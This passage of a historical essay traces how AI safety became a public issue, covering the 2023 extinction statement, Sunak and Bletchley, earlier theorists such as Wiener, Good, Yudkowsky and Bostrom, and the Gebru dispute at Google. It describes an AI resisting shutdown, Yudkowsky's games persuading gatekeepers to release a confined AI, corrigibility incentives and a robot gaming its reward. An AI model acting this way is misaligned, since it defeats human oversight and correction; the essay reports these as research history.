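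In giving their reasons, these three cited experts and developers as a group, and none of them named Hinton. His name came first on the list of signatories, so he contributed to whatever the statement achieved, but it isn't obvious that his resignation did. Demis Hassabis and other Google staff signed while keeping their jobs, and Hinton could probably have done the same.

The dates are awkward for the statement as well, because several governments' moves came before it:

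- In April the British government set up the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. This was before the news of Hinton's departure, too.
- On 23 May the White House published a research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its newsletter, the president's press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier.
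- On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

Chace wrote that no country's leader had raised the question before October. The Downing Street summary shows that one had done so about five months earlier, but this hardly weakens Chace's case for 2023.

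The meeting on 24 May may have mattered more than any public document, but the accounts of it conflict. Two people with knowledge of it told TIME that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning the conversation to risk, and that he asked why the three had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published six days later. Sunak may have seen an early copy, since the text circulated among the labs before its release, or the two sources may have confused this meeting with a later conversation.

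Sunak told the story the other way round in 2026, in the *AI's Mythos Moment* episode of the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the three executives had come to warn him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to deal with the risks. By his account, he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this," which led to the summit. In the version TIME heard, he had already invited the three men to the summit at the meeting.

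When Sunak explained where the summit came from, he credited a private conversation with three company heads and mentioned neither Hinton nor the statement. He was recalling events three years later, and he now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, so he has some reason to remember the companies' role favorably.

Clifford told the MPs that governments had to hold the summit before companies released a new generation of much more expensive models. He called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm". GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment behind them. More investment had so far meant more capable models, and nobody could say in advance what the new ones would be able to do.

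Journalists at the time saw several causes. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, recalled that British ministers had promised light-touch regulation in March but began to signal a tougher line as some scientists issued "apocalyptic warnings" and "people panicked about ChatGPT".

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that Biden had recently watched the new *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and "saw plenty more to worry about", as Fortune (2023) reported. Biden may already have been worried, but Reed's remark suggests that the policy changes of 2023 had no single cause.

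The official record therefore supports 2023 as the beginning much better than it supports the two events in the founding story. The statement gave politicians a sentence to quote and a list of names to cite, but much of what they used it to support was already under way.

### Common knowledge

The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* wanted to inform the public and to show AI researchers what their peers thought. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent reports that Dan Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". According to its preamble, the statement was also meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

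A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This is more than a fact that many people happen to know separately. The argument for why it mattered in 2023 goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher worries that AI could cause extinction but believes that few colleagues agree. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in the field wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers".
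2. Speaking up alone is risky. She might look like a crank or annoy her employer.
3. She therefore stays quiet. Her colleagues take her silence as a sign that she isn't worried, and those who share her worry stay quiet as well.
4. Private conversations help only a little. She may find ten people who agree with her, but she can't tell whether they know about each other or would back her in public.
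5. A published list of names solves this. Each reader learns who is worried, and also learns that everyone else can see the same list. The names come out together, so nobody has to go first.
6. The next person to speak runs less risk.

Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried, and each would say so publicly if they were sure 20 others would too. If each thinks only five colleagues share the worry, all 60 stay silent. A list of signatures could change that in a day, without anyone learning anything new about AI.

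Some evidence supports the premise that people worried in private. James W. Phillips (2023), a former Downing Street adviser, wrote in the *Spectator* that his team often spoke with researchers at the front line of AI, who believed that superintelligent systems were much closer than anyone was saying publicly, and that some were frightened of what they were building. Dominic Cummings, who left government in 2020, had brought Phillips in as an outsider, so some of these conversations may have taken place years before the summit. Later in 2023, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers found that the median respondent put at least a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something similarly bad. Some of them may have become more worried, or more willing to admit it, because of the events of that spring.

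Altman's behaviour also fits a 2023 start. He avoided the word "extinction" at the Senate hearing, then two weeks later signed a one-sentence statement that contained it, alongside his two main rivals.

But the argument doesn't explain the famous signatures well, because those people had already spoken out. Years earlier, Altman had publicly called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. Stuart Russell had written a whole book about controlling AI, and Hinton had told the *New York Times* about his fears at the start of May. The pause letter had also gathered more than a thousand signatures in March. The May statement mostly added names from inside the leading companies, such as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. If the list changed what anyone felt able to say, it probably did so for their subordinates. The case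 would be much stronger if somebody had asked researchers, before and after 30 May, how many of their colleagues they thought were worried.

The same reasoning is more convincing when applied to politicians. A prime minister who said on his own authority that AI might kill everyone would sound unhinged. Sunak could say it at the Royal Society because he was quoting hundreds of experts, and because his audience had probably already heard of their statement.

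### What 2014 and 2015 lacked

Public warnings from famous people were not enough to make AI safety a public issue in 2014. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller that year. In October, Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. A conference and an open letter followed in January 2015. Newspapers covered all of this, often with a picture of the Terminator.

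Government policy barely changed before 2023. The Obama White House considered the long-term risks of AI in a 2016 report and concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. In one sentence of its 2021 AI strategy, the British government promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. Claims that no government had noticed these risks before 2023 are therefore wrong, but neither government had set up a body to test AI models for them, and no head of government had called a summit about them.

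In 2023 the best-known people warning about AI included the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems, whereas in 2014 they were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Sunak said he was acting because the people building the technology were themselves warning about it.

The other difference was that by 2023 any minister could open ChatGPT and be startled by it, whereas an official in 2014 had no such system to test. Guterres had told the General Assembly in 2017 that AI would have a dramatic impact on work and society. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that generative AI had nonetheless "shocked and impressed" him. He was speaking at the Council's first debate on AI, which Britain had convened that July. Chace had expected self-driving cars to wake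 people up, but wrote that "instead it was ChatGPT and GPT-4".

It is hard to know which difference mattered more, because they arrived within a few months of each other. If the products mattered more, November 2022 is a better starting date for AI safety as a public issue than Hinton's departure from Google.

### Which changes lasted

The British institute has survived best. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it, along with some staff who had worked on the summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration later removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

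The summits continued, but their focus changed. Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two as AI *safety* summits. But France called its summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and neither the United States nor Britain signed its declaration. The Indian summit a year later gave extra attention to AI's uses in health, education and farming in poorer countries. Sunak told Smith that he was relaxed about the changing themes, although he agreed that Paris had felt like a turn away from the Bletchley agenda.

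He thought the pendulum had swung back by May 2026. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at finding software flaws that the company held back its general release and let the American government test it first. The companies had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing by a body linked to government, which Sunak called the "bare minimum". But Smith pointed out that no American law required a company to submit a model, and Sunak conceded that nobody had yet written down which models such testing should cover or who should decide. The danger of cyberattacks had revived the idea, and Sunak described it as a risk "that is already happening today".

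## The AI safety field's own account: decades of work before 2023

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked together during the war at Bletchley Park, which Sunak later chose for the 2023 summit. Both went on to write about machines that people might be unable to control. Histories by people in or near the AI safety field tend to start with these early writers or with a small institute that opened in 2000. By either account, the subject was more than twenty years old when Hinton left Google.

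### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing questioned the "commonplace" that nobody can make a machine think for them. He gave it as a talk around 1951 on a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, according to an abstract of the essay. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines, and asked what would follow. He expected the machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and concluded that at some stage people would have to expect them to take control.

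He didn't sound very worried. In another BBC talk that year, he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that even then humans would feel humbled as a species.

Turing predicted a loss of control without explaining why it would do harm. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than its users, even if it was no cleverer. Its operators may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

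Speed mattered more because Wiener expected machines to follow instructions literally, like the magic in fairy tales, even when the result wasn't what their owners wanted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to push the button in a missile war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. He wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

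This is close to a modern statement of the alignment problem. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that "we still have not solved it".

Good added the idea that machines might improve themselves. His 1965 paper defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and reasons as follows:

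1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

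The third step requires that improvements not get harder to find too quickly, an assumption Good doesn't defend there. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at twice the first generation's.

Unlike people who want to slow AI down, Good at first wanted it built soon. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers nearly always leave out the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought that humanity had too many problems to solve without help. He later changed his mind, and in 1998 he suggested that "extinction" should replace "survival". Barrat also traces the paper to Good's interest in neural networks, the technology on which Hinton built his career. IBM had asked Good in 1960 to evaluate an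 early neural network, the Perceptron, and he decided that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine.

None of these three men founded a field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls most of the thinking before 2000 "extremely speculative". In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge built on Good's ideas and warned of the "physical extinction of the human race". Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who studied catastrophes, put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Rees and Kurzweil both signed the extinction statement in 2023.

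### An institute that set out to build the machine

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 20, founded the first AI safety organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated mission at first was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but it later warned about self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that would, on the whole, act for humanity's benefit. He thought that the first AI able to improve itself might gain nearly absolute physical power, and that the outcome would then depend on its goals. In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and only where their wishes converged. Burden et al. object that this leaves a great deal open, including how much agreement counts as convergence.

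Yudkowsky also tried to test whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined. In 2002 he played a confined AI in two text conversations, each with a volunteer who could release it. Both volunteers let him out, as did a third in 2005. He later reported that he had failed to persuade the volunteers in two other games. The games are weak evidence about real AI systems because a human played the AI, there were few games, and Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret. But they did show that a person who has resolved not to release an AI can be persuaded to do it.

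The institute's purpose changed gradually. It dropped the original mission from its tax forms in 2007, and Burden et al. find it unclear exactly when Yudkowsky and his colleagues moved from hastening advanced AI to working on its dangers. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He had already introduced the best-known thought experiment in AI safety, in which a very capable AI has the goal of making paperclips. It converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for only a million doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting again.

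Two claims support the story. The first, Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a cleverer machine would not automatically be kinder. The second is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, because each of these helps with nearly any task. Fifteen years later, at the conference in May 2023, Hinton made much the same argument about subgoals.

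An off switch is the obvious remedy, and Nate Soares and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute examined it in a paper called "Corrigibility". They considered an AI that maximises a score, and asked what score it should get for letting people shut it down. If the score is too low, the AI will resist, and if it is too high, the AI will try to get itself shut down. Making the two outcomes equally attractive doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then prefers reckless plans. For example, if a safe plan is worth 10 points, the AI also receives 10 if somebody presses the button. It could instead try a gamble with a one in ten chance of 100 points and otherwise nothing, which is also worth 10 on average. But if it can get somebody to press the button whenever the gamble fails, it averages 19 points.

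Bostrom drew much of this material together in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden et al. think its publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. They also identify a weakness in the theory of this period, which mostly assumed that an advanced AI would consistently maximise some score. People have general intelligence without behaving like that, so it isn't obvious that a machine must.

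### Into machine learning

Stuart Russell was harder for critics to dismiss than Bostrom, a philosopher, because he was a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013. The next year he wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

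Russell restated Wiener's worry in terms of optimisation. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its goal mentions only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because even a small gain on the goal outweighs any loss elsewhere. An AI told only to get a passenger to the airport as fast as possible has no reason to avoid harming pedestrians. This can happen even if the machine is neither conscious nor hostile.

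Many machine-learning researchers were unimpressed. Some who worked on deep learning regarded Russell as a relic of an older style of AI, and Andrew Ng, a leading figure in the field, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought the two groups together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Demis Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton all signed the resulting open letter, which called for research on making AI robust and beneficial and stated the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hinton had therefore signed an AI safety letter eight years before he left Google. The letter was mild, and signing it didn't commit anyone to believing that AI threatened human extinction. Few researchers had been able to get money for this work before, but Musk gave $10 million for it, and within months the institute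 had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from 2016, turned the worry into a research programme that an ordinary machine-learning laboratory could work on. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five problems, using the example of a cleaning robot:

- Avoiding side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that gets it across the room faster.
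- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess should not simply close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what to throw away without asking its owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sets superintelligence aside, on the ground that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". Amodei and Olah, two of its authors, then worked in the same Google research group as Hinton. By the time Hinton left to speak freely about AI's dangers, people at the company had been publishing on AI safety for seven years.

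A year later a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, another author of "Concrete Problems", published a method for the oversight problem. People find it hard to write down exactly what they want, but they can usually say which of two attempts is better. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of short video clips and asked them to choose. They then trained a second program, the reward model, to predict the choices. If the model gives the two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

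e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

With rewards of 3 and 2, that comes to about 73 per cent. The researchers adjusted the model until its predictions fitted the human choices, and trained the AI to earn as much predicted reward as it could. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers also spent about two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

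The method also failed in a way Wiener would have recognised. A simulated robot trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI later used the same basic technique to make its language models, including the one behind ChatGPT, follow instructions, so safety research helped produce the chatbot that many accounts treat as the cause of safety concerns.

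Surveys from these years suggest that many researchers were already worried. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. A repeat survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, had 738 respondents. Their median was also 5 per cent, and nearly half of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

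The late 2023 survey again gave a median of 5 per cent. If these figures are roughly right, the events of 2023 hardly changed what the typical researcher believed, though they may well have changed what researchers would say publicly. The figures are uncertain, however, because only about a fifth of the people contacted in 2016 replied, and fewer in 2022, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The wording also affected the results, as the median rose to 10 per cent when the 2022 survey asked some respondents specifically about humans losing control of AI.

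### How the worry helped to start the companies

At the three companies whose heads signed the extinction statement, some of the founders were worried about AI before they started the company. The 2023 founding story presents AI companies as what people became worried about.

DeepMind came first, in 2010. Shane Legg, who founded it with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, gave an interview in 2011 to LessWrong, an online forum that had grown out of Yudkowsky's writing. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered virus or bacterium. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after the arrival of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. DeepMind was then a small, secretive firm with no product, so his answers are hard to see as marketing.

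*Timeline of AI safety* records that Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were the key funders of the early safety organisations. Both were also early investors in DeepMind. Hassabis and Legg got to know Thiel at the Singularity Institute's 2010 summit, where they both spoke.

OpenAI followed in December 2015. That February, Sam Altman had written the blog post containing the "greatest threat" line that Senator Blumenthal later quoted. In it, Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May, he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The company's launch announcement was more measured, but it also mentioned how much AI "could damage society if built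 or used incorrectly".

In his email, Altman gave the reasoning that connects worry about AI to the founding of AI companies: somebody will build this technology and it could be very dangerous, so it had better be somebody careful. Each new careful developer adds a competitor, and the next group of worried people can make the same argument about the existing developers. OpenAI's founders made it about Google. Dario Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which introduced itself in 2021 as "an AI safety and research company". Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. The largest investor in the next round was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was founded by a prominent effective altruist and collapsed in November 2022.

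Charitable funding followed the same pattern. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Yudkowsky's institute $3.75 million.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funded, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing a critic who thought OpenAI might kill everyone, and was looking back over seven years, but the documents from 2011 and 2015 make the general claim believable.

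They don't show that safety worries caused modern AI. The founders also wanted to do exciting science, and most wanted to get ahead of a rival. Google would have continued its AI work without any of them, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The worry probably explains why the leaders of the top AI companies in 2023 were willing to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction. Meta's leaders, who had no such history, didn't sign it.

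### Who was behind the extinction statement

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. The Center for AI Safety credits him with proposing a single sentence instead of a longer letter.

Krueger, who started the extinction statement, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee how he came to worry about AI. In 2012 Hinton's online lectures showed him how well neural networks worked, and he realised that deep learning might lead to superintelligent AI within a few decades. He went to study under Bengio in Montreal, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned about extinction, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

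*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) appeared in *New Scientist* on 20 April, eleven days before the *New York Times* reported Hinton's departure. Krueger quoted Turing's prediction that machines would take control and asked why more of today's experts were not "weighing in".

It is less clear who wrote the final 22 words. Dan Hendrycks said "we" when he described the drafting to Roose, which suggests that he and his staff at the Center settled the text, probably with Krueger's help. Hendrycks belonged to the same research tradition. One of his doctoral advisers at Berkeley was Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and in 2021 they published a kind of sequel, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", with Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman.

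Hendrycks founded the Center with Oliver Zhang in 2022, and most of its known funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, the month that ended with ChatGPT's release. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4,025,729 in April 2023. Open Philanthropy gave a further $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and research prizes, bringing the total to about $10.6 million.

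The second grant came a month before the statement, and some critics see money like this as evidence of a campaign. But both larger grants were for general support, which the Center could spend as it chose, and the first came before there was any public alarm for a campaign to use. The grants do show that the statement came from an organisation with a large budget and a professional staff. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, signed the statement.

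Staff at the Center for AI Safety gathered the signatures. Anyone who had followed the subject since 2015 would have recognized many of the names, including Russell, Tegmark, Tallinn, Hassabis and Altman. Other signatories, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the philosopher David Chalmers, were better known for different work. The Center also advertised that people who had written the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning had signed, which would have been a good answer to the complaint that only philosophers worried about the risks of AI.

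Hinton's name came first on the list of signatories and helped the statement spread. But nearly all the people who came up with the statement, drafted it, funded the organisation and collected the signatures had been involved in AI safety before he left Google.

### Arguments over ancestry

People who accept this longer history still disagree about when it began. *Timeline of AI safety* goes back to the golem and *Frankenstein*, but dates the first organisations to the years after 2000. Burden et al. also treat the 2000s as the start of formal work, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom began using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes. A machine-learning researcher might prefer 2016, when "Concrete Problems" gave the field questions that researchers could test on a computer. Krueger's experience supports the later date. When he arrived at one of the world's best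 deep-learning laboratories in 2013, Yudkowsky's institute was 13 years old but had made so little impression there that he could find nobody thinking about the problem.

The starting date depends partly on whether the early theory led to the later practice. The early theorists seem to have supplied people, money and questions more than techniques. Christiano, for example, wrote a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky before turning to machine learning. The problems also carried over, and "reward hacking" is a new name for what Wiener feared. Most of the methods, however, came from elsewhere. Learning from human preferences grew out of ordinary research on reinforcement learning and did not depend on theorems about off switches. Language models also turned out to be different from the single-minded maximisers of the early papers. They are first trained to predict text, and they learn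 a good deal about human values in the process.

Yudkowsky's side would reply that the hard part is still to come, because today's methods work on systems that people can still check, while the theory was always about systems that they can't. Krueger, who comes from machine learning, agrees at least about the methods. He told the committee that testing can show that an AI is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that none of the commonly mentioned techniques is adequate for superintelligent AI.

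The long history is also a story about founders, and it has some of the same faults as the one about 2023. It links the people who tell it to eminent predecessors, some of whom were added late. In 2013, the writer Jonah Sinick pointed out the resemblance between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a list of "earlier work on the topic". If people in the field were still discovering their predecessors 13 years after the institute opened, Wiener can hardly have been the source of their ideas. Good's influence is better established, because Vinge relied on him openly.

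The field's own account tends to pick out old remarks that now look prophetic and leave out people who worried about machines for other reasons. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of general AI in a 2004 book, apparently independently of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A separate field, machine ethics, held a symposium in 2005. AI ethics researchers, some of whom left Google over their own warnings well before Hinton did, hardly appear in the account.

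*Timeline of AI safety* also includes less flattering parts of the field's history: its early ties to transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology) and the money from FTX. Its claims are easy to check because they rest on dated papers, grants and letters rather than anyone's memory of a change of heart.

Insiders' accounts can also leave things out. The chronology's summary of 2023 credits ChatGPT with raising the profile of AI safety and the pause letter with starting the calls for a halt. It includes the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI that November, but omits Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, in which the heads of three leading AI companies publicly endorsed the field's central claim.

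## The AI ethics account: earlier warnings and departures at Google

AI ethics researchers date the important break with Google to more than two years before Hinton's departure. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, lost hers the following February. On this view, people at Google warned about the technology behind ChatGPT two years before the chatbot came out and lost their jobs as a result, while Hinton stayed at the company and said nothing in public.

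Their field began before the dispute, and *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) traces it to a workshop on fairness in machine learning that first met in 2014. Moritz Hardt, who co-founded the workshop, recalled that "people thought it was silly to work on this", because most of his peers assumed that humans were biased and algorithms weren't. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published tests of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misidentified the sex of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of white men. One of the programs that did badly was made by Microsoft, which employed Gebru at the time.

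### What "Stochastic Parrots" warned of

Gebru moved to Google later that year. In September 2020 she began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they brought in Mitchell and several others. They mostly gathered what other researchers had already found and ran no new experiments. Mitchell expected people to find the paper boring.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that a language model has only ever had text to learn from, so it has no access to what the text means. It stitches together word sequences according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", which makes it a parrot with an element of chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people are used to assuming that somebody intended whatever they read. The authors set out several costs and dangers:

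- Training can use a great deal of energy. One translation model, which researchers trained while a program searched for the best design, produced an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. (That was an extreme case. A single training run of Google's BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America.)
- Developers collect more text than anyone can check. OpenAI took GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Crude filters can also do harm. One discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which probably removed a lot of harmless writing by gay and transgender people along with the pornography.
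- Researchers put effort into beating language tests with ever larger models, and so have less time for methods that might achieve real understanding or work with less data.
- Fluent text can mislead people when nobody is accountable for it. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

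"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can document and consider possible harms before building a system. The risks it lists don't include extinction or loss of control.

The paper and Hinton both warned about mass-produced falsehood, which was Hinton's most immediate worry when he spoke to Metz. But Bender and Gebru were alarmed that people would trust systems that understand nothing, whereas Hinton had decided that the systems do understand and might soon outthink people. The paper's claim that no understanding takes place has held up less well than the rest of it, since it is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's results on the psychological tests that Wright cites. The warnings about bias and fake text don't depend on that claim.

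### Two accounts of how Gebru left

Gebru had told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the paper while drafting it, and he replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it". According to Simonite, the paper passed internal review and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru's manager read her the company's objections from a document that Kacholia had told him not to send.

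On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made the process more open in future. Otherwise she would leave after giving her team time to adjust. In the second, sent to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying they made no difference. The next evening Kacholia rejected the conditions and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She also said that parts of the second email were conduct unfit for a Google manager.

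Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Dean's message to staff. He said that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had then set conditions for staying, and that "we accept and respect her decision to resign". ACS reported that Gebru replied on Twitter that "I hadn't resigned" and that she had meant to discuss the matter after her holiday.

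The two sides agree on more than their wording suggests. Gebru did say she would leave if Google refused her terms. But Kacholia brought the departure date forward and cited a separate complaint as a reason, so "fired" seems the better word for what happened on 2 December.

It is much less clear why Google objected to the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, and others suspected rivalry with teams that worked on similar questions. Simonite could not establish who had made the decision. Dean later apologised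 for how the company had handled Gebru's exit, but not for the exit itself.

Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal, so she wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she had recorded. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender. The paper appeared in March with "Shmargaret Shmitchell", evidently Mitchell, listed as an author and "The Aether" as her employer.

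Both women wanted to go on criticising the technology from inside the company that was building it, and Google ended that. Hinton, by contrast, left in order to warn the public. Their departures are therefore not very similar to his as acts of protest, but they are better evidence of what could happen to employees who spoke up while still working at Google.

### How the press covered the departures

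Cade Metz covered both departures for the *New York Times*. In *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.*, Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) presented Gebru's exit as a sign of growing tension between Google's "outspoken work force and its buttoned-up senior management". Metz's 2023 article on Hinton, *"The Godfather of A.I." Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, was instead about what the technology might do to everybody. In it, Metz called Hinton's turn from pioneer to doomsayer "a remarkable moment for the technology industry".

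Other outlets varied more. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) framed the dispute as a personnel matter. NPR's report, which the Colorado station KUNC published online as *Google Employees Say Scientist's Ouster Was 'Unprecedented Research Censorship'* (2020), led with her colleagues' protest. Allyn (2023) covered Hinton for NPR, Fortune (2023) reported his regrets, and CNN published Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* (2023).

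| Report | Speaker | Label | Trouble described |
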